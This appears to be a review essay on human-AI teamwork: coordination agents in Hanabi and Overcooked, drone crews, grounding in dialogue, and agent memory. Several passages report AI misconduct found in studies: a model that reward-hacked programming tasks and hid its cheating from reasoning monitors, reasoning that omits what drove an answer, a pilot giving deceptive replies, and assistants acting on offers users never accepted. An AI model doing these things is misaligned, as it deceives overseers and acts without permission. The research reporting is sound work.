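Five errors may be enough to suggest a simple pattern in where an AI fails, but at an error rate of 0.1 percent, a person who works on ten cases a day would need about 500 working days to see that many. Until then, she may have to predict the AI's errors using only her own idea of what is difficult. She may also stop checking its answers after thirty correct ones in a row, a problem known as overreliance.

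People are also likely to delegate more to a better system, and He and colleagues show in theory how this can leave someone worse off. A person who expects an AI system to choose much as people do may still avoid one whose choices are very poor. If its choices improve a little, she may start to delegate decisions to it even though she would do better without it, because she still can't tell where it will fail. Further improvement would eventually make delegation worthwhile. He and colleagues did not test these predictions in their experiment.

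## How well an AI teammate can anticipate people

Members of a human team predict each other, as the surgeon and the nurse do. An AI teammate may be easy for people to predict but unable to predict them. The drone agent, for instance, would need to estimate when its operator is watching the video and predict what the operator will do if it reports a survivor.

An AI system can learn about people by working with them, but game-playing agents often need millions of games to learn, and few people will play that many. Developers therefore train agents with simulated partners, the simplest of which is a copy of the agent.

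### Training with copies

In self-play, an agent controls all the players in a game and improves by trial and error. This method produced programs that beat top players at Go and StarCraft. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why it is better for training opponents than teammates. If an agent has prepared for a perfect opponent, a human opponent's mistakes can only help it. In a cooperative game, the players share a score, so a partner's unexpected move can hurt both. In one of their examples, the agent tries for an outcome worth 8 points, which requires its partner to make the matching move. If a human partner does something else, they both get 1.

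Even a partner who makes no mistakes can be hard to coordinate with if there are several equally good ways to play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1.0 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing. An agent in self-play controls both players, so it settles on one of the nine and scores 1.0 every time. It has no reason to choose the tenth, which would score 0.1 less.

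A second agent, trained separately, also settles on one of the nine, but not necessarily the same one. When the two meet, they match 1 time in 9, so they earn on average

1/9 × 1.0 ≈ 0.11.

If both players had pulled the odd lever, they would have earned 0.9. The odd lever would be the better choice for strangers even if it paid only 0.2. A person might also choose it because it stands out, and then the self-trained agent would never pull the same lever.

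The conventions that agents develop in more complicated games are harder to spot. In the card game Hanabi, players see their teammates' cards but not their own, and they work together to play cards in the right order for up to 25 points. They can give a limited number of hints, each pointing out all the cards of one colour or number in a teammate's hand. Regular players give these hints extra meanings, and so do AI agents. In one pair of agents that Hu and colleagues examined, one used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while the other took it to mean "play your second card".

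These agents scored about 24 points with copies of themselves but averaged 2.5 with agents trained separately by the same method. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already reported scores barely above zero for such mixed pairs.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, randomly relabels the game for each player during training. In the lever game, it shuffles the nine identical levers, so an agent can't rely on a particular one of them but can still recognise the odd lever. In Hanabi, it shuffles the colours, which raised the average score of separately trained agents from 2.5 to 15.3. The score rose to 22.1 when the agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable.

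Twenty members of a board game club played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. For a rough comparison, pairs of people on one online platform average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). The self-play agent had averaged about 21 with separately trained versions of itself, so an agent can play well with unfamiliar AI partners and still play badly with people.

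### When people do the adapting

Carroll and colleagues tested how well agents trained by self-play work with people in a version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it as often as they can. The researchers trained some agents with other AI agents, and another with a neural network that imitated people, built from about 16 recorded games per kitchen.

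Sixty people each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with a model that imitates people scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied for the best score in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because real people, unlike the simulated ones, worked out how to get a good result from an awkward partner.

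The self-play agent worked awkwardly with people. In a kitchen with two pots, it used only the top one, and waited there for a soup while its partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way. The agent that had trained with an imitation of people sometimes gave way itself.

A team's score can therefore look acceptable because the person is making up for the agent. The score doesn't show how the person feels about this. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked players about it in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Twenty-nine people each played three games with the other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules based on common human conventions. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot,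 trusted it more and felt they understood it better.

Three players reached 24 points in at least one game with the other-play agent, yet all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored a total of 70 points with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower than novices did, probably because they had more conventions for it to violate. Serious players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss their play afterwards. Some people said the other-play agent took little effort to play with, but often because they had given up on cooperating with it.

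People can still rate an agent highly when its behaviour is learned. In a larger experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played Hanabi with two of eight agents. Some of the best-rated agents had learned by a method called off-belief learning. In its basic form, this method teaches an agent to act on what the cards and hints literally show and to ignore any convention behind them.

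The team's score again correlated only weakly with people's ratings of the teamwork (0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random). Obvious blunders seemed to matter more. People could press a button to mark a move as questionable, and in 43 percent of the cases where they marked an agent's card play, the information available to the agent showed that the card was unplayable.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

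If training with a copy of itself prepares an agent for too narrow a range of partners, the agent can train with many different ones instead. In fictitious co-play, developers train several agents by self-play and save versions of each from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then learns to play with all of these versions, including the clumsy early ones.

However, agents that all train for the highest score are unlikely to differ in the ways people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent still added onions to the pot, and the mixed soup was worthless.

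Other researchers have deliberately varied the training partners. The agent in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained with partners that played in distinct ways. In a test with 25 people in one kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score with an expert human partner, though the margin was barely statistically significant. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that an agent trained with a variety of imperfect partners had higher scores and fewer collisions in tests with 40 human players. Human-agent teams still generally scored lower than teams of two agents.

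Most of these agents trained in the same kitchens where researchers later tested them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchen as well as the partner. They first trained a population of self-play agents in many computer-generated kitchens, and the agents developed different habits. For example, when holding an onion just below a pot, some tended to put it in the pot and others to walk left.

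The final agent trained with this population in many kitchens. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's next move. When Zhang and colleagues removed this prediction task, agents coordinated worse with unfamiliar AI partners.

Seventy-three people then played a short game with each of six agents. The new agent scored highest, in two kitchens it had never seen. People also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. The experiment included no pairs of people, so it doesn't show how the agent compares with a human partner.

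Experts may be the hardest people for an AI teammate to work with. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) paired people ranging from newcomers to experts with Hanabi agents that had learned from human play. The agents tended to do better with non-experts, while experts did best with other experts, although there were few games in each group. The researchers also made the agents pause before moving, and pause longer when the choice was less clear, partly to stop people from recognising them as machines.

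### The same agent at two speeds

An agent may make the moves a person expects but at the wrong time. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested this by running a self-play agent with the same policy at two speeds in Overcooked. In their first study, the agent took an action in every frame of the game. In the second, it waited between actions for intervals drawn from recordings of human players.

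Each participant played 20 rounds with a partner and earned 20 cents for every soup the team delivered. In the human-AI teams, 91 people played with the fast agent and 85 with the slowed one. The researchers compared these teams with 62 pairs of people and with pairs of agents. They divided the human-AI teams' average result by that of the pairs of people or the pairs of agents, whichever did better, so a ratio above 1 would mean that the human-AI teams beat both.

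| | Machine speed | Human speed |
|---|---|---|
| People who played with the agent | 91 | 85 |
| Result compared with the better of the other two kinds of team | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Division of work | The person did more of everything | The agent did more with onions, the person more with dishes and deliveries |
| Balance of work within the team (higher is more even) | 1.27 | 1.39 |

Much of the rise from 0.13 to 0.75 may come from a change in what human-AI teams are compared with. Pairs of agents did far better than pairs of people at machine speed and about the same at human speed. In a hypothetical case, human-AI teams deliver 6 soups and pairs of people deliver 8 at either speed, while pairs of agents deliver 46 at machine speed and 8 at human speed. The ratio then rises from 6/46 = 0.13 to 6/8 = 0.75, although the human-AI teams have not improved. Roessling and colleagues write that the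 slower speed did not improve overall team performance.

Human-AI teams did worse than pairs of people at both speeds. The division of work is better evidence that timing matters. With the slowed agent, the two players took on more distinct roles and shared the work more evenly. With the fast agent, people did most of the work, even though a faster partner could in principle have done more.

This may be because the agent had trained only with partners that acted as often as it did. At machine speed, a human partner would have seemed to stand still for long periods. Roessling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest training agents with partners of many different speeds. An agent trained this way might work well with people without slowing down. In earlier simulations by Carroll and colleagues, an agent that planned for a partner with perfect movement similarly did badly with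 an imitation of slower human play.

The comparison with human pairs is also uncertain. Roessling and colleagues excluded participants who had missing data or did not complete basic actions. This removed 45 percent of the people recruited for the human pairs, compared with 10 percent in the first study and 22 percent in the second. If the excluded people were weaker players, the remaining human pairs would perform better than typical ones.

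### Conventions learned from text

Language models might avoid some of these problems because they learn from text written by people. That text often mentions that people meet at a famous landmark if they lose each other, which is information that self-play training doesn't include. Economists call the landmark a focal point, meaning an option that stands out enough for people to choose it without discussion.

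Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The aim was to choose the same option as an unknown partner. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they favoured options in the middle while people used a wider range of cues.

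Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to or above the human level. More reasoning did not help. One model often wrote a long argument and then picked the first option on a randomly ordered list.

These scores measure the chance that two randomly chosen members of the same group give the same answer. If all people choose heads and all models choose tails, both groups get a perfect score, but a person paired with a model never matches. So a human-level score doesn't establish that a model would coordinate with a human. Aharon and colleagues came closer to testing that with a bargaining game, in which they paired a model's choices with students' recorded choices. The model did about as well as a simple rule that gave each disk on the board to the nearer player.

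### Knowing what a partner thinks and acting on it

An AI teammate also can't work out from general conventions what a particular person believes at a particular moment. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer this, using recordings of 25 pairs of people doing a map task. The guide had a map with a route on it, and the follower had to draw that route on a map that showed only the landmarks. They communicated by typing.

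The pairs produced 2,987 actions, such as sending a message or erasing a line. Participants briefly reported their thoughts at three points during the task. Afterwards, they chose labels for each of their actions to describe how they had understood the team's goal, what they thought their partner intended, and their own reasoning. The labels for reasoning included carrying out an agreed plan and repairing a misunderstanding.

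Chen and colleagues then gave language models the history of a session and asked them to predict the labels for a person's next turn. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5.5 in sessions where the guide could see the follower's drawing. The last column shows how often participants in the test sessions used the most common label.

| Label to predict | Guide | Follower | Most common label, both roles |
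|---|---|---|---|
| The team's goal | 41% | 72% | 57% |
| The partner's intention | 37% | 75% | 71% |
| The person's own reasoning | 29% | 60% | 47% |

A person's private reasoning was harder for models to predict than the goal or the partner's intention, which people often reveal in what they write. The last column casts doubt on even the better results, because a program that always guessed the most common label would have done roughly as well as GPT-5.5 across both roles. Smaller models that Chen and colleagues trained on part of the data sometimes did much better at predicting the follower's labels, so the history contains useful clues.

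A correct inference is also of little use unless it changes what the model does. Chen and colleagues tested part of this by giving models the labels that participants had chosen and asking the models to predict each participant's next action. GPT-5.5's accuracy at predicting the type of action a follower would take rose only from 56 to 58 percent, and in the same sessions its predictions of what followers would write became less accurate. The labels may have been too coarse to help, since "carrying out an agreed plan" could describe almost any action. The models only observed two people and never had to act as a partner.

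Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, studied models that did have to act, using a card game called The Mind. Two players hold cards numbered from 1 to 100 and must play them all in ascending order without communicating. Each player can infer the partner's cards only from the cards already played and how long the partner waits.

Say that you hold the 40, and your partner is equally likely to have the 20 or the 60 as their lowest card. After 15 seconds, your partner has played nothing. If someone with the 20 would wait that long 10 percent of the time, and someone with the 60 would do so 80 percent of the time, the probability that your partner has the 60 is now

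0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89 percent.

You can therefore play the 40 with some confidence. A player who simply waited a fixed time for each number would miss this information.

Yang and colleagues had 150 people and several AI models play with computer partners that followed fixed strategies. The best models played at least as many cards correctly as people did. The researchers compared the players' moves with six strategies. One that used silence as evidence usually fitted the larger models best, and it also fitted people in several conditions. This is evidence that players made inferences during the game, although a good fit doesn't prove that a model calculates probabilities.

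The models handled time less well. Most of them received the game as text stating how many seconds had passed, and their timing changed when the researchers updated this text every quarter of a second instead of every second. They seemed to respond partly to the number of updates. Agents that played in real time through the same screen as people could match human success but took much longer to finish.

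Yang and colleagues also conclude that the models, unlike people, did not adapt efficiently to their partners during the game. The table shows how often players put down a card too early in the first and last thirds of their cards when playing with partners that adjusted their speed.

| Player | Partner's strategy | First third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Fixed wait per number | 18.8% | 12.6% |
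| People | Silence as evidence | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6 | Fixed wait per number | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 | Silence as evidence | 10.0% | 7.2% |

With the first kind of partner, only people improved. With the second, people and GPT-6 both reduced their errors by a little over a quarter, so the difference in adaptation is less clear than the conclusion suggests. GPT-6 also made fewer errors at the start than people did at the end, which left it less room to improve, and it played only ten games with each partner. No person played with a model, so the experiment can't show whether a model would learn a hesitant human partner's timing or the person would have to learn the model's.

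## How people and AI systems tell each other what they know and intend

Players of The Mind have to interpret silence because the rules forbid them to talk. Most teams can talk, so a few words can correct a wrong guess before it does harm. If the surgeon says he may have to open the abdomen, the nurse no longer has to predict it. But teammates also learn a lot from each other without words, and they keep checking that they have understood each other. An AI system that writes clear sentences doesn't necessarily do either.

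### Words, voices and watching the work

During an operation, the nurse draws on the surgeon's tone, hesitations, gaze and posture as well as his words. She can also watch the operation on the screen, so if she sees a clip slip off, she knows he needs another without being told.

The table shows which of these channels remain when the teammate is an AI system.

| Channel | Text agent | Voice agent | Robot or on-screen figure |
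|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Tone of voice | No | Artificial | Artificial, if it speaks |
| Hesitation | Delays, often with other causes | Delays, often with other causes | Pauses in speech or movement, often with other causes |
| Gaze and posture | No | No | Only if designers add them |
| Watching the work | If both can see the same screen or files | If both can see the same screen or files | Often |

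A channel that people use with each other may carry different information when an AI system uses it. A surgeon who pauses before answering is often unsure, but an AI system may pause because of a slow network or a long calculation. A robot's head may turn towards the instrument tray even though its camera is somewhere else. Cues from people can also be lost, because an agent that receives only text can't detect the alarm in its operator's voice.

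The common but disputed claim that 93 percent of communication is nonverbal comes from experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published in 1967 on how people judge a speaker's feelings from single words, tone and facial expression. The figure doesn't apply to factual messages, such as a nurse telling a surgeon that the patient is allergic to penicillin.

Typing instead of speaking may harm a team's performance less than one would expect. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) compared ten three-person crews who controlled a simulated drone while talking over headsets with ten who typed. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message. The crews who spoke scored higher on every mission, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

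In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) review experiments in which one person helped another repair a bicycle. Pairs finished about 25 percent faster side by side than at a distance, and a video link did not make up the difference. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that seeing the work is often more useful than seeing the other person's face. An AI teammate without a face could therefore still be easy to follow if people can see what it is doing.

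Hanna and Richards, in *The impact of multimodal communication on a shared mental model* (2018), studied people working with Charlie, an on-screen virtual scientist who both talked and acted. Participants took turns with Charlie to fence in an animal, and he recommended where to build next and explained why. In the main analysis, which covered about 15 schoolchildren, those who thought more highly of Charlie's messages and actions also reported more shared understanding with him, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.90.

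The children rated this shared understanding themselves, so the correlations concern whether they felt they shared a model with Charlie, not whether they actually did. Correlations this high within one questionnaire also suggest that children who liked Charlie rated him highly on everything. The researchers also logged behaviour, and Charlie's program compared participants' recommendations with its own plan. A measure of shared taskwork knowledge based on the logs rose from 43 percent in the first round to 83 percent in the fourth. Some of that rise may come from the game itself, which left only two places to choose from after the first round.

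### How people check that they have understood

Common ground is the knowledge that people in a conversation know they share. In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people build it, a process they called grounding. One person says something, and the other gives some sign of having understood, such as "OK", a relevant reply or the right action. If the sign is missing or wrong, one of them asks a question or rephrases. They move on once they are certain enough for their purpose that they have understood each other. Pilots and air traffic controllers need to be far more certain of this than people talking in a checkout queue.

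Suppose the operator of the search drone tells its agent, "Search the building by the bridge." There are two buildings by the bridge, so the agent asks, "The school or the pumping station?" The operator answers, "The school," and the agent replies, "Going to the school now." The check takes a few seconds, and either of them can still correct a mistake.

Suppose the operator says, "Search the building by the bridge," and the agent wrongly assumes that this means the pumping station. The agent replies, "Understood, searching the building by the bridge." The operator thinks the agent has understood and turns to another screen, but the agent has only repeated the ambiguous words. If it had replied, "Going to the pumping station now," the operator could have noticed the mistake.

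The operator could have avoided the problem by giving an exact address. But people usually prefer to say something short and let the other person ask if it isn't clear, because that takes less work overall than composing a perfect message every time. Clark and Brennan called this the principle of least collaborative effort. Short messages work only if the listener notices any ambiguity and asks about it.

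### A drone crew with a synthetic pilot

Teammates also have to pass on information that nobody has asked for. Cooke, who had earlier proposed the theory of interactive team cognition, worked with colleagues to test whether a computer program could do this as one member of a crew of three. The crew has 40 minutes to photograph 11 or 12 targets and communicates by typing. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good.

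Thirty crews flew five missions each, all with ordinary participants as navigator and photographer. Ten crews had a "synthetic" pilot, a program built on a computer model of human memory and thought. Ten had an inexperienced human pilot. In the other ten, the pilot was an experimenter who knew the job and followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right time.

| Average | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced human | Scripted expert |
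|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates volunteered by the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with the synthetic pilot had about the same team score as crews with an inexperienced human, and the difference between 293 and 249 could be due to chance. But the crews with the synthetic pilot were less efficient at processing each target, a task that takes close coordination. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) reported the same findings in a journal article, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, and concluded that such programs need to get better at working as part of a team.

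Cooke and colleagues attribute the shortfall to these crews asking for information ("pulling") more than they volunteered it ("pushing"). Human crews tend to ask less as they gain experience. Between the first and last missions, questions about other members' status fell from 14.2 to 7.4 in crews with an inexperienced human pilot, but stayed between 5 and 6 in crews with a synthetic pilot.

The counts support only part of this explanation. Crews with the synthetic pilot volunteered less information and repeated themselves more, but they also asked fewer questions than the other crews from the start, so they may simply have communicated less. The synthetic pilot had trouble with freely worded messages, so the researchers gave its crewmates a template, which could have discouraged conversation.

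The synthetic pilot had scored 889 in 120 test runs with simple software partners, more than the average human pilot. With human crewmates, its score fell to 608, and in four missions it stopped interacting with them altogether. The self-trained Hanabi agents also did better with software partners than with people.

Crews with the scripted expert scored high, which suggests that one member who communicates well can improve the whole crew. But the expert was also a better pilot, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from communication.

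In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues used the same task to study a pilot that never volunteered information. The 30 crews believed the pilot was an AI system, but it was an experimenter following a script. When parts of the system began to fail, the other two members of each crew volunteered more information to each other and trusted each other more, but trusted the pilot less. The pilot's silence may not be why they trusted it less, because it had also caused some of the failures, and in one it gave deceptive replies while flying the drone to an enemy position.

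In the study's detailed results, the navigator volunteered more information to the pilot than any other member did to a teammate, and volunteered more during the failures than before. This contradicts the study's summary, which states that people also volunteered less to the pilot during the failures. People may keep informing an AI teammate that does not volunteer information in return, at least when their role requires it.

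### Language models and common ground

Language models can handle free wording, which removes the synthetic pilot's most obvious handicap. But early chatbots rarely checked that they had understood. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used 300 recorded conversations in which someone taught English, gave emotional support or asked for a donation. GPT-3.5 wrote a replacement for each of that person's messages, based on the conversation up to that point. Its messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8 percent of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6 percent.

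Shaikh and colleagues also concluded that preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer people prefer, makes the problem worse. Their evidence is mixed. In the emotional-support conversations, it reduced one small model's follow-up questions from 20 to 16 percent of messages but raised its acknowledgements from 12 to 19 percent. The model's agreement with people about when to use either fell throughout, though the margins of error were wide. A change to GPT-3.5's instructions raised its follow-up questions to 42 percent, compared with 28 percent for people. More questions aren't necessarily better, since asking about things that are already clear wastes time.

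The benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues tests whether two partners understand each other, which counting the questions they ask can't show. In each puzzle, one partner sees a pattern of four tiles and guides the other in choosing those tiles from a set of 24 and placing them. Forty people each solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1 through typed messages. In half the pairs, the partner giving instructions could also see the other's board.

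Pairs solved more puzzles when they shared a view of the board. In earlier studies of human pairs, people who lost the shared view made up for it by talking and checking more. The pairs with GPT-4.1 asked for clarification and corrected each other less often without the shared view, and they did not improve over the four puzzles. When one participant asked whether a tile was right, GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next tile. Another participant told it to rotate a tile by 90 degrees, then had to give the same correction in the next puzzle.

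Some participants did adapt to GPT-4.1. It referred to tiles by the identification numbers in its software, and they began to use those numbers too. This made their instructions exact, but they had to remember which number belonged to which tile.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested human pairs, which Poelitz and colleagues did not. A "director" described 12 similar-looking baskets so that a "matcher" could put them in the right order, and each pair did this four times with the same baskets. The AI partner was GPT-5.2.

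| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in the first round | Change over four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | 80% | Rose to over 90% |
| Human and AI | 22 | Lowest of the four | No improvement |
| AI and human | 17 | 85% | Fell by about 15 points a round |
| AI and AI | 18 | 92% | Fell to 77% |

Human pairs soon settled on short names. One pair called a basket the "scary rodent", and another referred to "the one we worked hard on last time". GPT-5.2 kept giving long descriptions, sometimes with new details that confused its partner, and sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. As matcher, it often repeated a description in full, as the drone agent had repeated its ambiguous instruction, and then picked the wrong basket. Some human matchers asked it questions at first but then gave up.

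GPT-5.2 did all this with its reasoning switched off, because Zeng and colleagues wanted it to respond quickly. In one or two further trials with its reasoning set to high, pairs of AI systems scored 92, 92, 83 and 100 percent. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground in these scores because the scores don't rise steadily, but the scores were already too high to rise much. The decline may have come from the reasoning setting as much as from an inability to build common ground. Nobody tested whether people would have done better with a director that reasoned first.

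Zeng and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2026) in which partners completed 50 rounds and learned after each whether the choice was right. Human pairs and AI pairs both became more accurate and more consistent in their wording. Human-AI pairs did poorly, even when the researchers told the model to write short, humanlike descriptions. AI systems may therefore be able to develop a common language with each other but not with people.

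### Whether an AI system can explain itself

Teammates also need to know why someone acted as they did, so they can predict what that person will do next time. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* notes that interviews and surveys give some insight into how a person thinks, although introspection is not fully reliable. A colleague's account is still useful because teammates can check it. If a surgeon says he opened the abdomen because he couldn't see the torn vessel, the nurse can compare this with what she saw and with what he does in the next operation.

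Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. They draw on this text to produce the answer, but the answer can also depend on things the text leaves out.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In the other cases, a human partner would have read an argument for the answer without learning that the hint had led the model to it.

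Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model at the AI company OpenAI that had learned to cheat on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). When they penalised it for showing an intention to cheat in its written reasoning, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. They recommend against putting strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. Similarly, a hospital that punished nurses for reporting mistakes might receive fewer reports without having fewer mistakes.

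Written reasoning is therefore better for finding problems than for ruling them out. If the drone agent writes that it will finish its search pattern before reporting a survivor, the operator should take that seriously, but if it doesn't mention survivors, the operator still can't be sure that it will interrupt the search to report one.

An AI system can also state how confident it is. If its stated confidence always matched how often it was right, people would have much less need to learn its error boundary. In the assembly-line game, for example, they could accept any judgement with a stated confidence above 80 percent. But if the system stated 90 percent confidence and was right only 75 percent of the time, a player who expected to gain 2 cents per judgement would lose 1 cent on average.

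People can also misread a model's confidence from the way it writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording better reflected the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right. Designers can therefore reduce some of the problem by changing how models express uncertainty.

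### What an AI system can report better than a person

In some ways, an AI system can keep its teammates better informed than any person could. It can record everything it receives and does, whereas a nurse can't replay exactly what she saw twenty minutes ago. It can also display its battery level and route continuously, and give the same report to ten people without tiring or leaving anything out. Two AI systems can use the same memory, as the repair robots on the virtual spacecraft did.

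Such records are also more reliable than a model's explanation of itself. If separate software records that the drone's camera detected a person at 14:02 and that the drone flew on, the operator doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what happened. The log may not show why the drone flew on, but the operator can check the agent's explanation against it.

The drone-crew experiment supports this case too. The most successful pilot followed a script, which a program can also do. An AI teammate can volunteer information without insight into people's minds if its designers know in advance who will need what. Designers can predict this more easily when every target calls for the same exchange than in a flood, where the operator may need something nobody planned for.

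Somebody also has to read what the system reports. In the first round of the basket task, a person and an AI director together used about twice as many words as two people did. More information doesn't always help AI systems either. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that giving agents files of background information increased costs without generally improving their success.

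A record can also preserve what someone said without showing whether anyone agreed to it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with personal assistants in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. In one example, an assistant offers to decline sales pitches without asking the user each time. The user accepts the offer in one version of the history and ignores it in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the offer, and ask the user if they ignored it.

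The best combination of language model and memory software got both cases in a pair right only 23 percent of the time. With one memory program, the model Qwen acted without permission on 26 percent of the ignored offers but failed in 87 percent of the pairs, so at least 61 percent of the pairs must have failed for another reason, such as the model asking again about something the user had already accepted. Chen and colleagues used small, inexpensive models, and larger ones may do better.

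When the researchers gave this system the text of the earlier offers, it acted on 53 percent of the ignored ones, about twice as many as before. Marking whether the user had accepted each offer helped much more than supplying the text alone, raising Qwen's success rate from 9 to 34 percent and DeepSeek's from 7 to 41 percent, though Gemini's stayed near zero. Chen and colleagues then built a program that tracked what the user had accepted and checked that record before the assistant did anything consequential. The program improved the results in every combination they tested.

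## What repeated work with an AI teaches each side

A surgeon and a nurse who often operate together learn about each other from the same operations. When a person and an AI system work together for months, the person remembers how the system behaved, but the system keeps only what its developers have arranged for it to store. The developers can also replace it overnight with a version that behaves differently.

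### Three kinds of familiarity with an AI

The operator of the search drone may know from years of experience that language-model agents tend to accept vague instructions without asking questions. She may also know that this version of the agent mistakes floating debris for people at dusk. The agent's files may record that she wants short reports. These are three kinds of familiarity, and a team can have one without the others.

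| Kind of familiarity | What it needs | How a team loses it |
|---|---|---|
| The person's general knowledge of such systems | Experience with several systems, or training | Gradually, as the technology changes |
| The person's knowledge of this version | Repeated work with it, and feedback on when it was right | Suddenly, when developers change the model or its instructions |
| The system's record of this person and team | Storage, and a way to find the right entry when it matters | Someone deletes it, the team changes supplier, or the entry goes out of date |

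General knowledge may help less with a new version than one would expect. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the wording of requests from 246 people who used GPT-3.5 on a public chat service and then tried GPT-4. By their last few sessions with GPT-3.5, each person's wording hardly varied. When they switched, it changed noticeably, about as much as a typical new user's wording varies at the start. They seem to have begun exploring again, although they may also have brought different tasks to the new model. In the experiment on economic choices, people who used systems like GPT-4o more often were also no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices than people who used them less.

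### What an AI system retains

Suppose the operator tells the drone agent, "Report anyone you find in the water at once, even if the battery is low, because they may have only minutes." Whether the agent follows this instruction next month depends on where the system stores it.

The instruction probably won't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any text. Developers usually keep these fixed between releases. They can train a model further on one customer's data, but a conversation doesn't by itself retrain the model.

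The instruction does enter the context window, so the agent can follow it for the rest of the session. When a session grows too long for the window, software often replaces the older text with a summary. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), which examines software projects that ran for months, reports that these summaries tend to keep the plan but lose the reasons for it. The agent might retain "report people in the water" but not the reason, and so fail to report someone clinging to a sinking car. Agents that had lost information also proposed work the project already contained.

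Many systems add a stored memory, a separate program that saves notes from one session and retrieves those that seem relevant in another. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) says such a memory must take in, revise, forget and retrieve information, and argues that current designs don't do all of this reliably. For example, if a rescue boat later takes over all searches of open water, the program has to revise the note about people in the water, or the agent may follow the old instruction. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) reports that some systems also store information as numerical representations instead of text, which makes it harder for a person to check.

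Finally, someone can write the instruction in a project file that people and agents both read. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that agents read a shared store of decisions, reasons and discoveries at the start of every session and add to it at the end. It compares this store to a transactive memory system. When the model changes, the new version can still read what the old one wrote. But it may interpret the same words differently, and an outdated file doesn't produce an error message.

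### Records that outlast their meaning

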